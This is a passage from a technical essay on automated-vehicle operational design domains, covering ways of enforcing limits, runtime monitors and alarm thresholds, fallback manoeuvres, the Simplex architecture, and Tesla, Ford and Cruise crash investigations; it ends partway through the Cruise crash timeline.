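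The word "wet" matters there because the road stays wet after the rain sensor returns to zero. ISO lets makers attach durations to limits, and its example is a domain that includes up to two minutes of heavy rain. The shuttle's makers could likewise treat a street as wet for two hours after the last shower. With ten attributes, they would have 45 pairs to examine in this way.

### Five ways to enforce a limit

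A finished table changes nothing until somebody connects it to the vehicle or to the people who run it.

| Method | Example for the shuttle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Map restriction: the software works only on approved roads | No route leaves the mapped streets | The road has changed since it was mapped |
| Speed cap: the software limits speed, always or in set conditions | 40 km/h on wet slopes | The cap is too high, or the condition goes undetected |
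| Weather hold: the control room stops departures | No departures when the forecast exceeds 2.5 mm an hour | A shower catches shuttles already on the road |
| Dispatch rule: the booking system refuses unsuitable trips | No trip that would end after the sun drops below 5° | The trip takes longer than planned |
| Permit condition: an authority allows service only on stated terms | No service in the market street on Saturdays | Nothing physically prevents a breach |

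Map restrictions suit features that don't move. Ford allows hands-free BlueCruise only on designated roads, which Shepardson (Reuters, 2026) reports make up 97% of US and Canadian highways without intersections or traffic signals. Map suppliers now sell data for this purpose, according to the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026). But maps go out of date, and at the Philadelphia crash site the Ford's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph.

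A speed cap is useful only if it is set low enough. The Ford had an optional function that keeps the car near the posted limit, but drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over. The function was apparently not switched on in Philadelphia, and at that setting the car could still have entered the 45 mph zone at 65 mph. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph, which NTSB considered well beyond what the car's automatic emergency braking could handle.

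Weather holds and dispatch rules apply before a trip starts and can use information the vehicle lacks, such as a forecast or an events calendar. ISO requires that either the dispatcher or the automated system be able to compare current conditions with the ODD. But advance checks can't cover the whole trip. If a shuttle leaves 20 minutes before its daylight limit and a 15-minute journey takes 25, it will be outside its ODD with passengers on board. Only a check during the trip, by the vehicle or by someone watching it, can catch that.

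A permit condition lets an outside authority limit the operating domain. French law distinguishes the conditions for which a transport system was designed from its "field of use", meaning the conditions attached to particular routes or areas. The field of use can be narrower than the design domain but not wider. ISO notes that a city council can also write its own ODD into a contract when it buys a service. Neither a permit nor a contract can stop a vehicle, so the operator still has to turn the condition into a map restriction or a dispatch rule, and the authority has to check that it did.

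### Where may a driver switch it on?

A private car's owner has no dispatcher, so if the software does not enforce a limit, the only safeguard left is a warning in the owner's manual. Since a crash near Williston, Florida, Tesla and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, have disagreed about whether that warning is enough.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a lorry's semitrailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reported that the road was a divided highway with occasional intersections, and that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads. The software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph. NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system had "worked as designed". NTSB asked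 six carmakers to add safeguards to prevent Level 2 systems from being used outside the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, the regulator, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so.

Tesla held that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. This position has some merit. Cruise control works on country lanes, and nobody proposes blocking it there. A driver can also see roadworks that are not on any map, and remains responsible for the driving throughout. Judging whether a road is suitable takes only a moment, and people are better at that than at watching a machine for an hour.

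SAE International's definitions limit Level 2 features to certain conditions, so Level 2 systems do have an operating domain. But NTSB's main argument was the practical one that people are poor at supervising automation, and after many uneventful miles they come to trust a system in places where it will eventually fail. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

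After Williston, Tesla shortened the time before a hands-off warning and made the timing depend partly on the road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. The car could therefore distinguish between roads to some extent, but Tesla used this ability to adjust a warning rather than to block Autopilot. In October 2021 NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk to ask again for a limit on where Autopilot could operate. The other five carmakers had replied to the recommendations, but Tesla had not officially responded in four years (IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*). In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot.

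The dispute was still open in 2026. In its March report on the Ford crashes, NTSB praised Ford for enforcing its road limits in software instead of relying on drivers to respect them, and found that carmakers still differed substantially. The Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5, so each maker of a Level 2 system decides for itself. NTSB asked the department to issue guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. The points it listed don't explicitly include limits on roads, although one of them, reducing misuse, could cover that. Only NHTSA, not NTSB, can compel carmakers to act, and ArcaMax reported in 2026 that NHTSA's investigation of the Ford crashes was continuing.

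The Ford cases also show that a map restriction can do little alone, since both cars were on approved roads. In the other crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, a distracted driver hit a stationary car on an ordinary stretch of interstate, killing its driver. A block like Ford's could have prevented Autopilot from operating on the road near Williston, which is a good reason to have one, but it does nothing about a driver who stops watching on a road where the system is allowed.

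### Things that nobody listed

ISO's list includes road surfaces and work zones, but no list contains everything that matters. For example, a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back doors of a van might confuse the shuttle's perception software, and the makers are unlikely to have written a limit on photographs. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or event of the place where a system operates. According to ASAM, BSI's PAS 1883 also acknowledges that its list of attributes is incomplete.

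ASAM's answer is to measure completeness against a taxonomy. A taxonomy is finite, unlike a list of everything in the world, so the makers can place every attribute in it inside or outside the ODD. Restrictive mode forces them to do so. The shuttle's first draft did not mention road surfaces, so in that mode it would have allowed none, and the shuttle could not have left its depot until the makers had decided about dry asphalt, wet asphalt and ice. Restrictive mode would therefore have exposed the January problem, but it would not help with the van, because the software can't exclude something for which it has no attribute.

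ISO relies on a clear boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. That works for a listed condition such as rain, but an unlisted condition never triggers the fallback. In Shakeri's terms, a street with the van and the same street without it are the same point in the operational domain if they differ only in an unlisted attribute. Any specification written in the listed attributes will therefore admit both or exclude both. The makers could exclude the street altogether, but only if they already suspected a problem.

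DGITM proposes leaving individual hazards, such as a child running into the road, out of the ODD. The list would then describe only places and general conditions, and the system would have to cope with whatever hazards arise within them. DGITM argues that if the ODD included hazards, a system would be highly automated for some and only partially automated for others, and a driver could not predict when it would hand back control. DGITM concedes that the distinction between conditions and hazards is not entirely clear-cut, because visibility and traffic density belong on the list but also affect how well a system copes with hazards.

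This is the most convincing of the three answers, partly because if the shuttle brakes violently for the photograph and injures a passenger, its makers cannot argue that photographs were outside its ODD. They have to show by testing that the shuttle copes with what turns up in a town centre, and they need monitors that can detect an unfamiliar input even when conditions are within every listed limit. If testing shows that the shuttle cannot handle a hazard, they can still add an attribute to the ODD or remove a street from it. ISO expects an ODD to shrink as well as grow during development.

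## Building monitors and setting their thresholds

A monitor that only checks the shuttle's ODD table will not react to the van with a photograph of a cyclist on its doors, so the makers also need monitors that check the sensors and neural networks for problems. They must also set the score at which each monitor makes the shuttle react. Because domain exits are rare, even a very accurate monitor can give far more false alarms than true ones.

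### Checking the conditions and the sensors

The simplest monitor compares a measured condition with its limit in the ODD. For example, the shuttle is outside its domain once measured rainfall reaches 2.5 mm an hour. Engineers can verify and certify such monitors because they follow explicit rules, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The choice of sensor still matters, because a common type of rain gauge registers rain in steps of 0.2 mm, which at 2.5 mm an hour means one step about every five minutes. A shuttle at 50 km/h travels four kilometres in that time.

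A condition check misses anything unlisted, and it also depends on a correct reading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions software that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. If the shuttle's makers had used an air temperature above 3 °C as their substitute for "no ice", a check with that mistake would treat 28 °F, which is below freezing, as 28 °C and wrongly pass.

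Sensor-health monitors check whether an instrument is working. For a camera, the software can measure the frame rate, the share of pixels that are pure white, or the sharpness of edges. For lidar, it can count the laser pulses that return. Engineers record the normal range of each measure with a clean sensor and treat values outside it as a fault. These checks catch mud, loose cables and often a low sun, but they miss a camera knocked one degree out of line. That camera still delivers sharp pictures, but it misplaces a pedestrian 30 metres away by half a metre.

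To find the crooked camera, the makers can compare it with the lidar. Suppose the camera places the pedestrian 1.2 metres to the right of the shuttle's path, with a typical error of 0.15 metres, and the lidar places her 0.7 metres to the right, with a typical error of 0.05. The usual score divides the difference by the combined error:

|1.2 − 0.7| / √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 3.2

If both sensors were working properly and their errors followed a bell curve, a score this high would come up fewer than two times in 1,000 comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that is about once a minute.

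Software can also compare a component's output with its own recent output. A pedestrian who vanishes for one frame and reappears in the next was probably there throughout. Both kinds of comparison fail when the two outputs are wrong in the same way, and for some tasks there is little to compare with. As Dario and colleagues note, computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so a second interpretation of a camera image will usually come from another network.

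### Scores from inside the network

A network attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the monitor of model uncertainty that needs the least computation rejects detections that score below a cut-off. Because a network can give a wrong detection a high score, researchers also measure how much the answer changes when they change the network. In an ensemble, several separately trained networks process the same image. If five of them put the probability that a shape is a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.29. The standard deviation serves as the uncertainty score, and 0.29 is large. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it several times with random parts switched off.

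Both methods take computing time. A loop that repeats ten times a second leaves at most 20 milliseconds for each of five runs done in sequence. Both methods also miss errors that all the versions share. For example, five networks trained on the same pictures may well all classify the photograph on the van as a cyclist.

A monitor can also check the values inside the network. To build a box monitor, engineers record the values in one layer each time the network makes a correct detection on the training images. They sort these records into groups and note each neuron's smallest and largest value in each group. These ranges define a box for each group. During operation, the monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside every box. It can miss a wrong detection whose values fall inside one.

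### Comparing an input with the training data

Out-of-distribution detection compares a new input with the training data. Researchers often count box monitors and confidence scores under this name too, but Dario and colleagues reserve it for methods that examine the input itself, since an odd value inside the network may come from an odd image or from a flaw in the network. They adapted a method that is simple enough to follow by hand:

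1. For every training image, compute four properties: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Put each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to the values of each property. Its density is *f*(*x*) = *x*^(α−1) (1 − *x*)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) makes the total area 1.
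3. Choose a small share *q*, such as 1%, and find the limits *L* and *U* that cut off the extreme ends of the curve.
4. During operation, compute the same four properties of each new image and reject it if, for any property, *x* < *L* or *x* > *U*.

One way to fit the curve uses only the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s*. With *k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, the shape values are α = *mk* and β = (1 − *m*)*k*. If the shuttle's training images have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then *k* is 24 and both α and β are 12. Cutting 1% off each end gives limits of 0.27 and 0.73, so the monitor rejects an image taken facing the sun with a brightness of 0.8. It also rejects some ordinary images. The limits on each property exclude 2% of them, and if the four properties varied independently, about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴) would fail at least one test.

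The method has two blind spots. One is unusual combinations. Suppose that brightness and saturation tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9, and a new image is two standard deviations above the mean in brightness and two below it in saturation. Neither value is extreme enough for rejection, but the pair is very strange. The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes the correlation into account. For two properties that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their means,

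*D*² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²)

which gives this image a distance of 8.9. An image two standard deviations above the mean in both properties gets only 2.1.

The monitor also misses new content in a scene. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a developer trains a network on daytime images and then uses it at night. In semantic shift, the scene contains something new. Four averages over a whole picture can detect nightfall, but they miss the van's doors, which are no brighter or more colourful than any other van's. To detect the doors, a monitor would have to interpret what the picture shows, which Dario and colleagues describe as the harder task.

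### Permitted but unfamiliar, familiar but forbidden

The training data contain whatever somebody happened to record, which seldom matches the ODD exactly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. The network may never learn a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, if only a few training images show it. A network can also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

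An input can also resemble the training data but lie outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images against their ODD for an aircraft's landing system, only 64% of the images were inside it. They removed the other 36% because a network trained on the whole set would have learned from many approaches that the aircraft was not supposed to fly. The shuttle could have the same problem. If its perception network learned from a winter's driving in another city, an out-of-distribution detector will not flag a snowy street, even though the shuttle still cannot brake on it.

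Out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough guide to errors, because networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. The shuttle needs both an ODD check for the snow and a check on the network for the rare sign.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shuttle is outside its domain in 1 minute of every 10,000. A monitor catches 99% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. A fleet of 50 shuttles running ten hours a day covers a million minutes in about a month. In that time, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 minutes outside the domain and gives about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

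In general, if *p* is the share of minutes outside the domain, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on the town as on the monitor. Where exits are ten times as common, half of the same monitor's alarms are real. The shuttle's makers therefore need more than the supplier's 99% and 0.1%. They also need to know how often exits occur, which they have to measure on their own streets.

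Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the shuttle does after an alarm. Ten false alarms are a nuisance if the shuttle only slows down, but a hazard if it stops in a live traffic lane each time.

The makers can trade missed exit minutes against needless alarms by moving the threshold. Suppose the monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in ordinary minutes and 5.4 in exit minutes. The middle row below then shows the monitor just described. The last column assumes that one missed exit minute is as bad as 1,000 needless alarms.

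| Threshold | Exit minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms per million minutes | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost, in needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99.9 | about 10,000 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3.09 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% | about 2,000 |
| 4.00 | 92 | 32 | 74% | about 8,100 |

The highest threshold gives by far the most trustworthy alarms, yet it costs four times as much as the middle one because it misses eight exit minutes. Decision theory gives the exact optimum. The shuttle should react when the score is more likely in an exit minute than in an ordinary one by a factor of at least

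(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm / (*p* × cost of a miss)

Here that factor is about 10, and the score reaches it at 3.13. The figure of 1,000 comes from a judgement about how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a risk, not from the formula. The makers should be able to defend it as they would the penalties in the planner's cost function.

### Margins, second readings and second monitors

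The makers must leave a margin for sensor error in addition to the one for the fallback. Suppose the rain sensor's readings scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm an hour. If the shuttle reacts at a reading of 2.5 mm an hour, it will react only half the time when the true rate is 2.5. To make it react 99% of the time at that rate, the makers must lower the trigger by 2.33 standard deviations, to 1.8 mm an hour. The lower trigger also means losing some service in rain that the shuttle could have handled.

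A persistence check reduces false alarms by making the shuttle wait until a second reading confirms the first. If the two readings err independently, both will be false in only one in a million ordinary minutes. The same arithmetic applies when two different monitors must agree. The makers can instead let either monitor trigger the response alone, which catches more exits but also causes more false alarms.

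| Arrangement | Exit minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms per million minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading from one monitor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two must agree, errors independent | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two must agree, half of false alarms shared | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| Either is enough, errors independent | 99.99 | 2,000 | 5% |

If the second reading comes ten seconds after the first, the shuttle, moving at 50 km/h, travels another 139 metres in between. That delay is tolerable when drizzle is turning into rain, but too long when a camera is blinded and a pedestrian is ahead.

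The third row is more realistic than the second. A low sun that causes one false reading will still be low ten seconds later, and it will dazzle a second camera too. When half of one monitor's false alarms also occur on the other, the proportion of alarms that are real drops from 99% to 16%, not far above its starting value.

Shared causes of failure also make a pair of monitors less effective when an alarm from either one is enough. One monitor misses 1 of the 100 exit minutes, and two independent monitors together miss an average of 0.01. But if a fifth of the first monitor's misses come from something that also disables the second, such as mud on a shared camera, the pair misses about 0.2, twenty times as many. Adding a third monitor on the same camera would hardly help. Pairing a rain sensor with a weather service, or a camera with a radar, helps more because different things cause each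 to fail.

### Three monitors on an aircraft's approach

Dario and colleagues measured the effect of combining monitors in practice. They trained a small network to find the runway in the view from a landing aircraft, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the predicted outline closely matched the true one. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

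An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach. The four-property method then checked for out-of-distribution images. After the network had run, a box monitor checked the values in the network's last layer. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
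| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues rightly conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is not far below the sum of the separate gains. But the monitors together do only somewhat better than chance. They reject 41% of the images and remove 9.7 of the 20.2 points of error, while rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the network is still wrong 18% of the time. Only the box monitor clearly beats chance on its own, since 38% of the images it rejects are ones the network got wrong. This comparison is less fair to the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to keep the aircraft within conditions for which there is evidence, whether or not the network would have worked outside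 them.

The ranking changed when they added artificial noise, fog, blur and excess brightness to the test images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught errors on fewer than 5%, probably because the noise had disrupted the network values it relied on. In the thickest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was wrong on only 29%. Both monitors missed most of the errors caused by a medium blur resembling frosted glass. The network was wrong on 39% of those images, and the two monitors together caught errors on 11%.

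Dario and colleagues acknowledge that monitors that reject so many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical use. They deliberately used simple detectors, and more sophisticated ones may do better. Still, their experiment is a reason not to assume that adding monitors makes a system safe, and any developer could run the same comparison with random rejection.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

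Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating a monitor of this kind in millions of private cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), like Autopilot, is a Level 2 system. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software that detects when the cameras' view has degraded and warns the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A second notice with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

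In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. At 105 km/h a car covers 29 metres a second, so a driver who gets one second's warning may hit the obstacle before touching the brake. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

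This looks like the shared-cause problem. Glare that hides a car from the perception software can also go undetected by the software meant to detect glare, if both use the same images. Radar does not depend on visible light. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for all related materials.

Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents. It suspected that the crash count was too low for part of the period, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search. Tesla had said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera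 signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the degradation caused by glare.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks for almost everything an engineer would need to redo the threshold calculation. It requests the confidence value that triggers each alert, the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, and the time between an obstruction's first appearance, its detection and the alert. It also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. It then asks about the "FSD Degraded" alert. In 2024 Tesla changed this alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate but real ones easier to overlook.

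The letter includes a question about whether Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" matches the system's design. If the system were designed to operate in all conditions, there would be no boundary for a monitor to check.

On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed an investigation into the opposite error, unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. One decision does not settle how many needless reactions are acceptable to avoid one missed hazard, but it fits the view that misses should weigh more than needless reactions.

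An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on alert thresholds and false braking. No recall or closure appears to have followed by early December 2026.

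## Choosing what happens when a tripwire is crossed

Tesla's camera monitor can warn a driver. The shuttle has no driver, so its makers must decide in advance what it will do after each alarm. Stopping immediately can leave a vehicle in a dangerous place, but a vehicle that has misjudged its situation can do harm while driving to a safer one.

### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

| Response | Example for the shuttle | What must still work | Main drawback |
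|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Rain begins on a slope | All the main functions, with less margin | No help if the place itself is the danger |
| Restrict manoeuvres | A side radar fails, so the shuttle stops changing lanes | Sensors covering the remaining directions | Some trips become impossible |
| Ask a person | Unannounced roadworks | The data link, and a safe place to wait | The person may be slow or mistaken |
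| Pull over | One of two computers fails | Steering, brakes, and a view of the kerb and the traffic behind | An impaired vehicle keeps moving |
| Stop in lane | The forward sensors go blank | Brakes | Everyone else has to avoid it |

The table lists responses from the mildest interruption to the most abrupt, and later entries are not necessarily safer. Stopping in the lane comes last because it requires the least capability from a damaged vehicle.

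Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, graded its responses to malfunctions in a similar way. Cruise (2024) listed five "degraded states" in a filing with a Californian regulator. In the first, the vehicle has a harmless fault and works until the end of its shift. In the second, it finishes its trip under tighter limits and returns to base. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, a backup system slows it gradually while steering it clear of places such as junctions. In the fifth, it brakes quickly to a stop in its lane.

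Slowing down is often enough when conditions change but the vehicle is intact. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another on a motorway when rain begins and a previously safe gap becomes too short. With the RSS formula and the values used earlier, the safe gap at 105 km/h is 75 metres. If rain cuts the rear car's assured braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows to 113 metres. Slowing to 95 km/h reduces it to 85 metres, and the car opens a gap of that size in about four seconds. Under the paper's thresholds, the car carries on if it can still brake hard enough for an emergency and will regain a safe gap soon enough. Otherwise it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the drive to a minimal risk condition.

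### What a gentle stop costs

Gentle braking takes more time and distance. The earlier stopping formula gives the distance, and the time is the speed divided by the braking rate. The shuttle's passengers may be standing, so its makers choose a gentle 2 m/s² for non-emergency stops.

| | 50 km/h | 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 6.9 s | 14.6 s |
| Braking distance | 48 m | 213 m |
| Distance including a half-second delay | 55 m | 227 m |
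| Distance in which a driver behind can stop at night | 59 m | 179 m |

To stop gently for an obstacle at 105 km/h, a vehicle must recognise it from 227 metres away. If its sensors can recognise it only from 150 metres, the vehicle can stop gently only from speeds up to about 85 km/h. Similarly, the shuttle reliably detects pedestrians from 30 metres, so it can stop gently for them from no more than 36 km/h. From 50 km/h it has to brake hard.

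The last row of the table covers other drivers, and assumes that they take 2.5 seconds to react and then brake at 4 m/s². Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed a crash for Cruise, cites studies in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. In a town, a driver who comes upon the stopped shuttle needs 59 metres to stop and often has that much room. On a motorway, the same driver needs 179 metres, and a collision at full speed has 4.4 times the energy of one in town. If a vehicle arrives in the lane every three seconds, 200 drivers have to avoid the stationary vehicle during a ten-minute wait for help. If one driver in 10,000 failed to do so, each wait would carry a 2% risk of a crash.

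Unless the fault prevents it from detecting the road ahead, a motorway vehicle should therefore try to reach the shoulder, even though that means driving further with the fault.

Stopping on a town street is not always safe either. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation by several of them in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged that fallback unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. They add that a manoeuvre carried out without regard to the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well.

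### Ten seconds for the driver

At Level 3, the vehicle signals the driver to take over and must handle the situation if the driver does not respond. UN Regulation 157 sets the timing for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the system must manage all situations, including failures, while it is active. When it signals a handover, it switches off whatever the driver was watching on the car's displays.

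The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has still not taken over, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, and should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. For a foreseeable exit, such as the end of the motorway, the system must make the demand early enough that the car could stop before that point.

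The first version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. At that speed, ten seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 m/s² takes 201 metres. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. At 130 km/h, the same sequence takes 524 metres. No car's sensors reliably detect roadworks at that distance, so the system needs a map or a traffic service to know about them in advance. The amendment also added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, which matter more at 130 km/h than in a 60 km/h traffic jam. The stopping manoeuvre is needed because drivers vary in how quickly they regain a grasp of the road, and some take too long.

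### A simple controller behind a complex one

A faulty planner may be the wrong component to carry out the fallback. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" addresses this problem by describing the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Programmers have proved that a slow sorting method is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They let the fast method rearrange the items, but not add, remove or alter any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow method sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has faults.

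A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead, and to let the complex controller do anything that leaves the machine in a state from which the simple controller could still recover it. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controls are complex, its secondary controls derive from those of the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controls can handle. Automatic recovery systems in other aircraft take over from a pilot on a similar principle.

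Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give exact definitions. A state is **recoverable** if the simple controller could take over from it and keep the machine safe from then on, with no time limit. It is a **switching state** if the complex controller could take the machine from it to an unrecoverable state before the next check. At each check, the switching software does the following:

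1. It reads the machine's state and the complex controller's current command.
2. It works out every state the machine could reach before the next check, allowing for uncertainty.
3. It leaves the complex controller in charge if none of those states is unsafe and every state possible at the next check is recoverable.
4. Otherwise it hands control to the simple controller.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the next state is certain to be recoverable too, or the simple controller takes over while it can still succeed.

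For the shuttle, suppose the simple controller does nothing except brake at *b* = 2 m/s² in its lane. A stationary obstacle lies at a distance *D*. The state is recoverable if the shuttle can stop in time, which means that

*v*² / 2*b* ≤ *D*

We can prove that braking then works using the quantity *v*²/2*b* − *D*. During braking, *v*²/2*b* and the distance *D* shrink at the same rate, so the quantity stays constant. If it starts at zero or less, the shuttle cannot pass through the obstacle, because that would make *D* negative and the quantity positive. Yang and colleagues call a function with this property a barrier certificate, and they use software to find certificates for machines too complicated to analyze by hand. Computed certificates can be overcautious. For a car approaching a stop sign at position 11.3, Yang and colleagues had to treat the sign as if it stood at 10.

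The shuttle must switch slightly before the recoverable states run out. If the planner might accelerate at up to *a* during the time Δ*t* until the next check, it may stay in control only while

*v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*² + (*v* + *a*Δ*t*)² / 2*b* ≤ *D*

At 50 km/h, with *a* also 2 m/s² and ten checks a second, the left side comes to 51.0 metres. The last recoverable distance is 48.2 metres, so the states between 48.2 and 51.0 metres are switching states. With only two checks a second, the shuttle would have to switch at 62.6 metres. If the shuttle knows that the planner is commanding a steady speed, it can wait until 49.6 metres with ten checks a second.

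The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold on the road. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware, but Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, note that a physical failure can change how a machine moves and so invalidate the original design. Ice can do the same. If the shuttle can brake at only 1 m/s², a switch at 51 metres comes far too late, and the verified controller drives it into the obstacle at about 34 km/h. The guarantee also relies on unverified perception software to measure the distance *D*. Finally, the proof treats a stationary shuttle as safe. On a motorway, the makers would have to count a stop in a live lane as unsafe, which would leave far fewer recoverable states, and the simple controller would have to become more complex so that it could find the shoulder.

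### Cruise, San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's robotaxi could respond to a collision in several ways, and this time it selected the wrong one. Exponent reconstructed the events in the analysis that Cruise filed.

At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, which had no passengers, and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

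| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers a degraded state |
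| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

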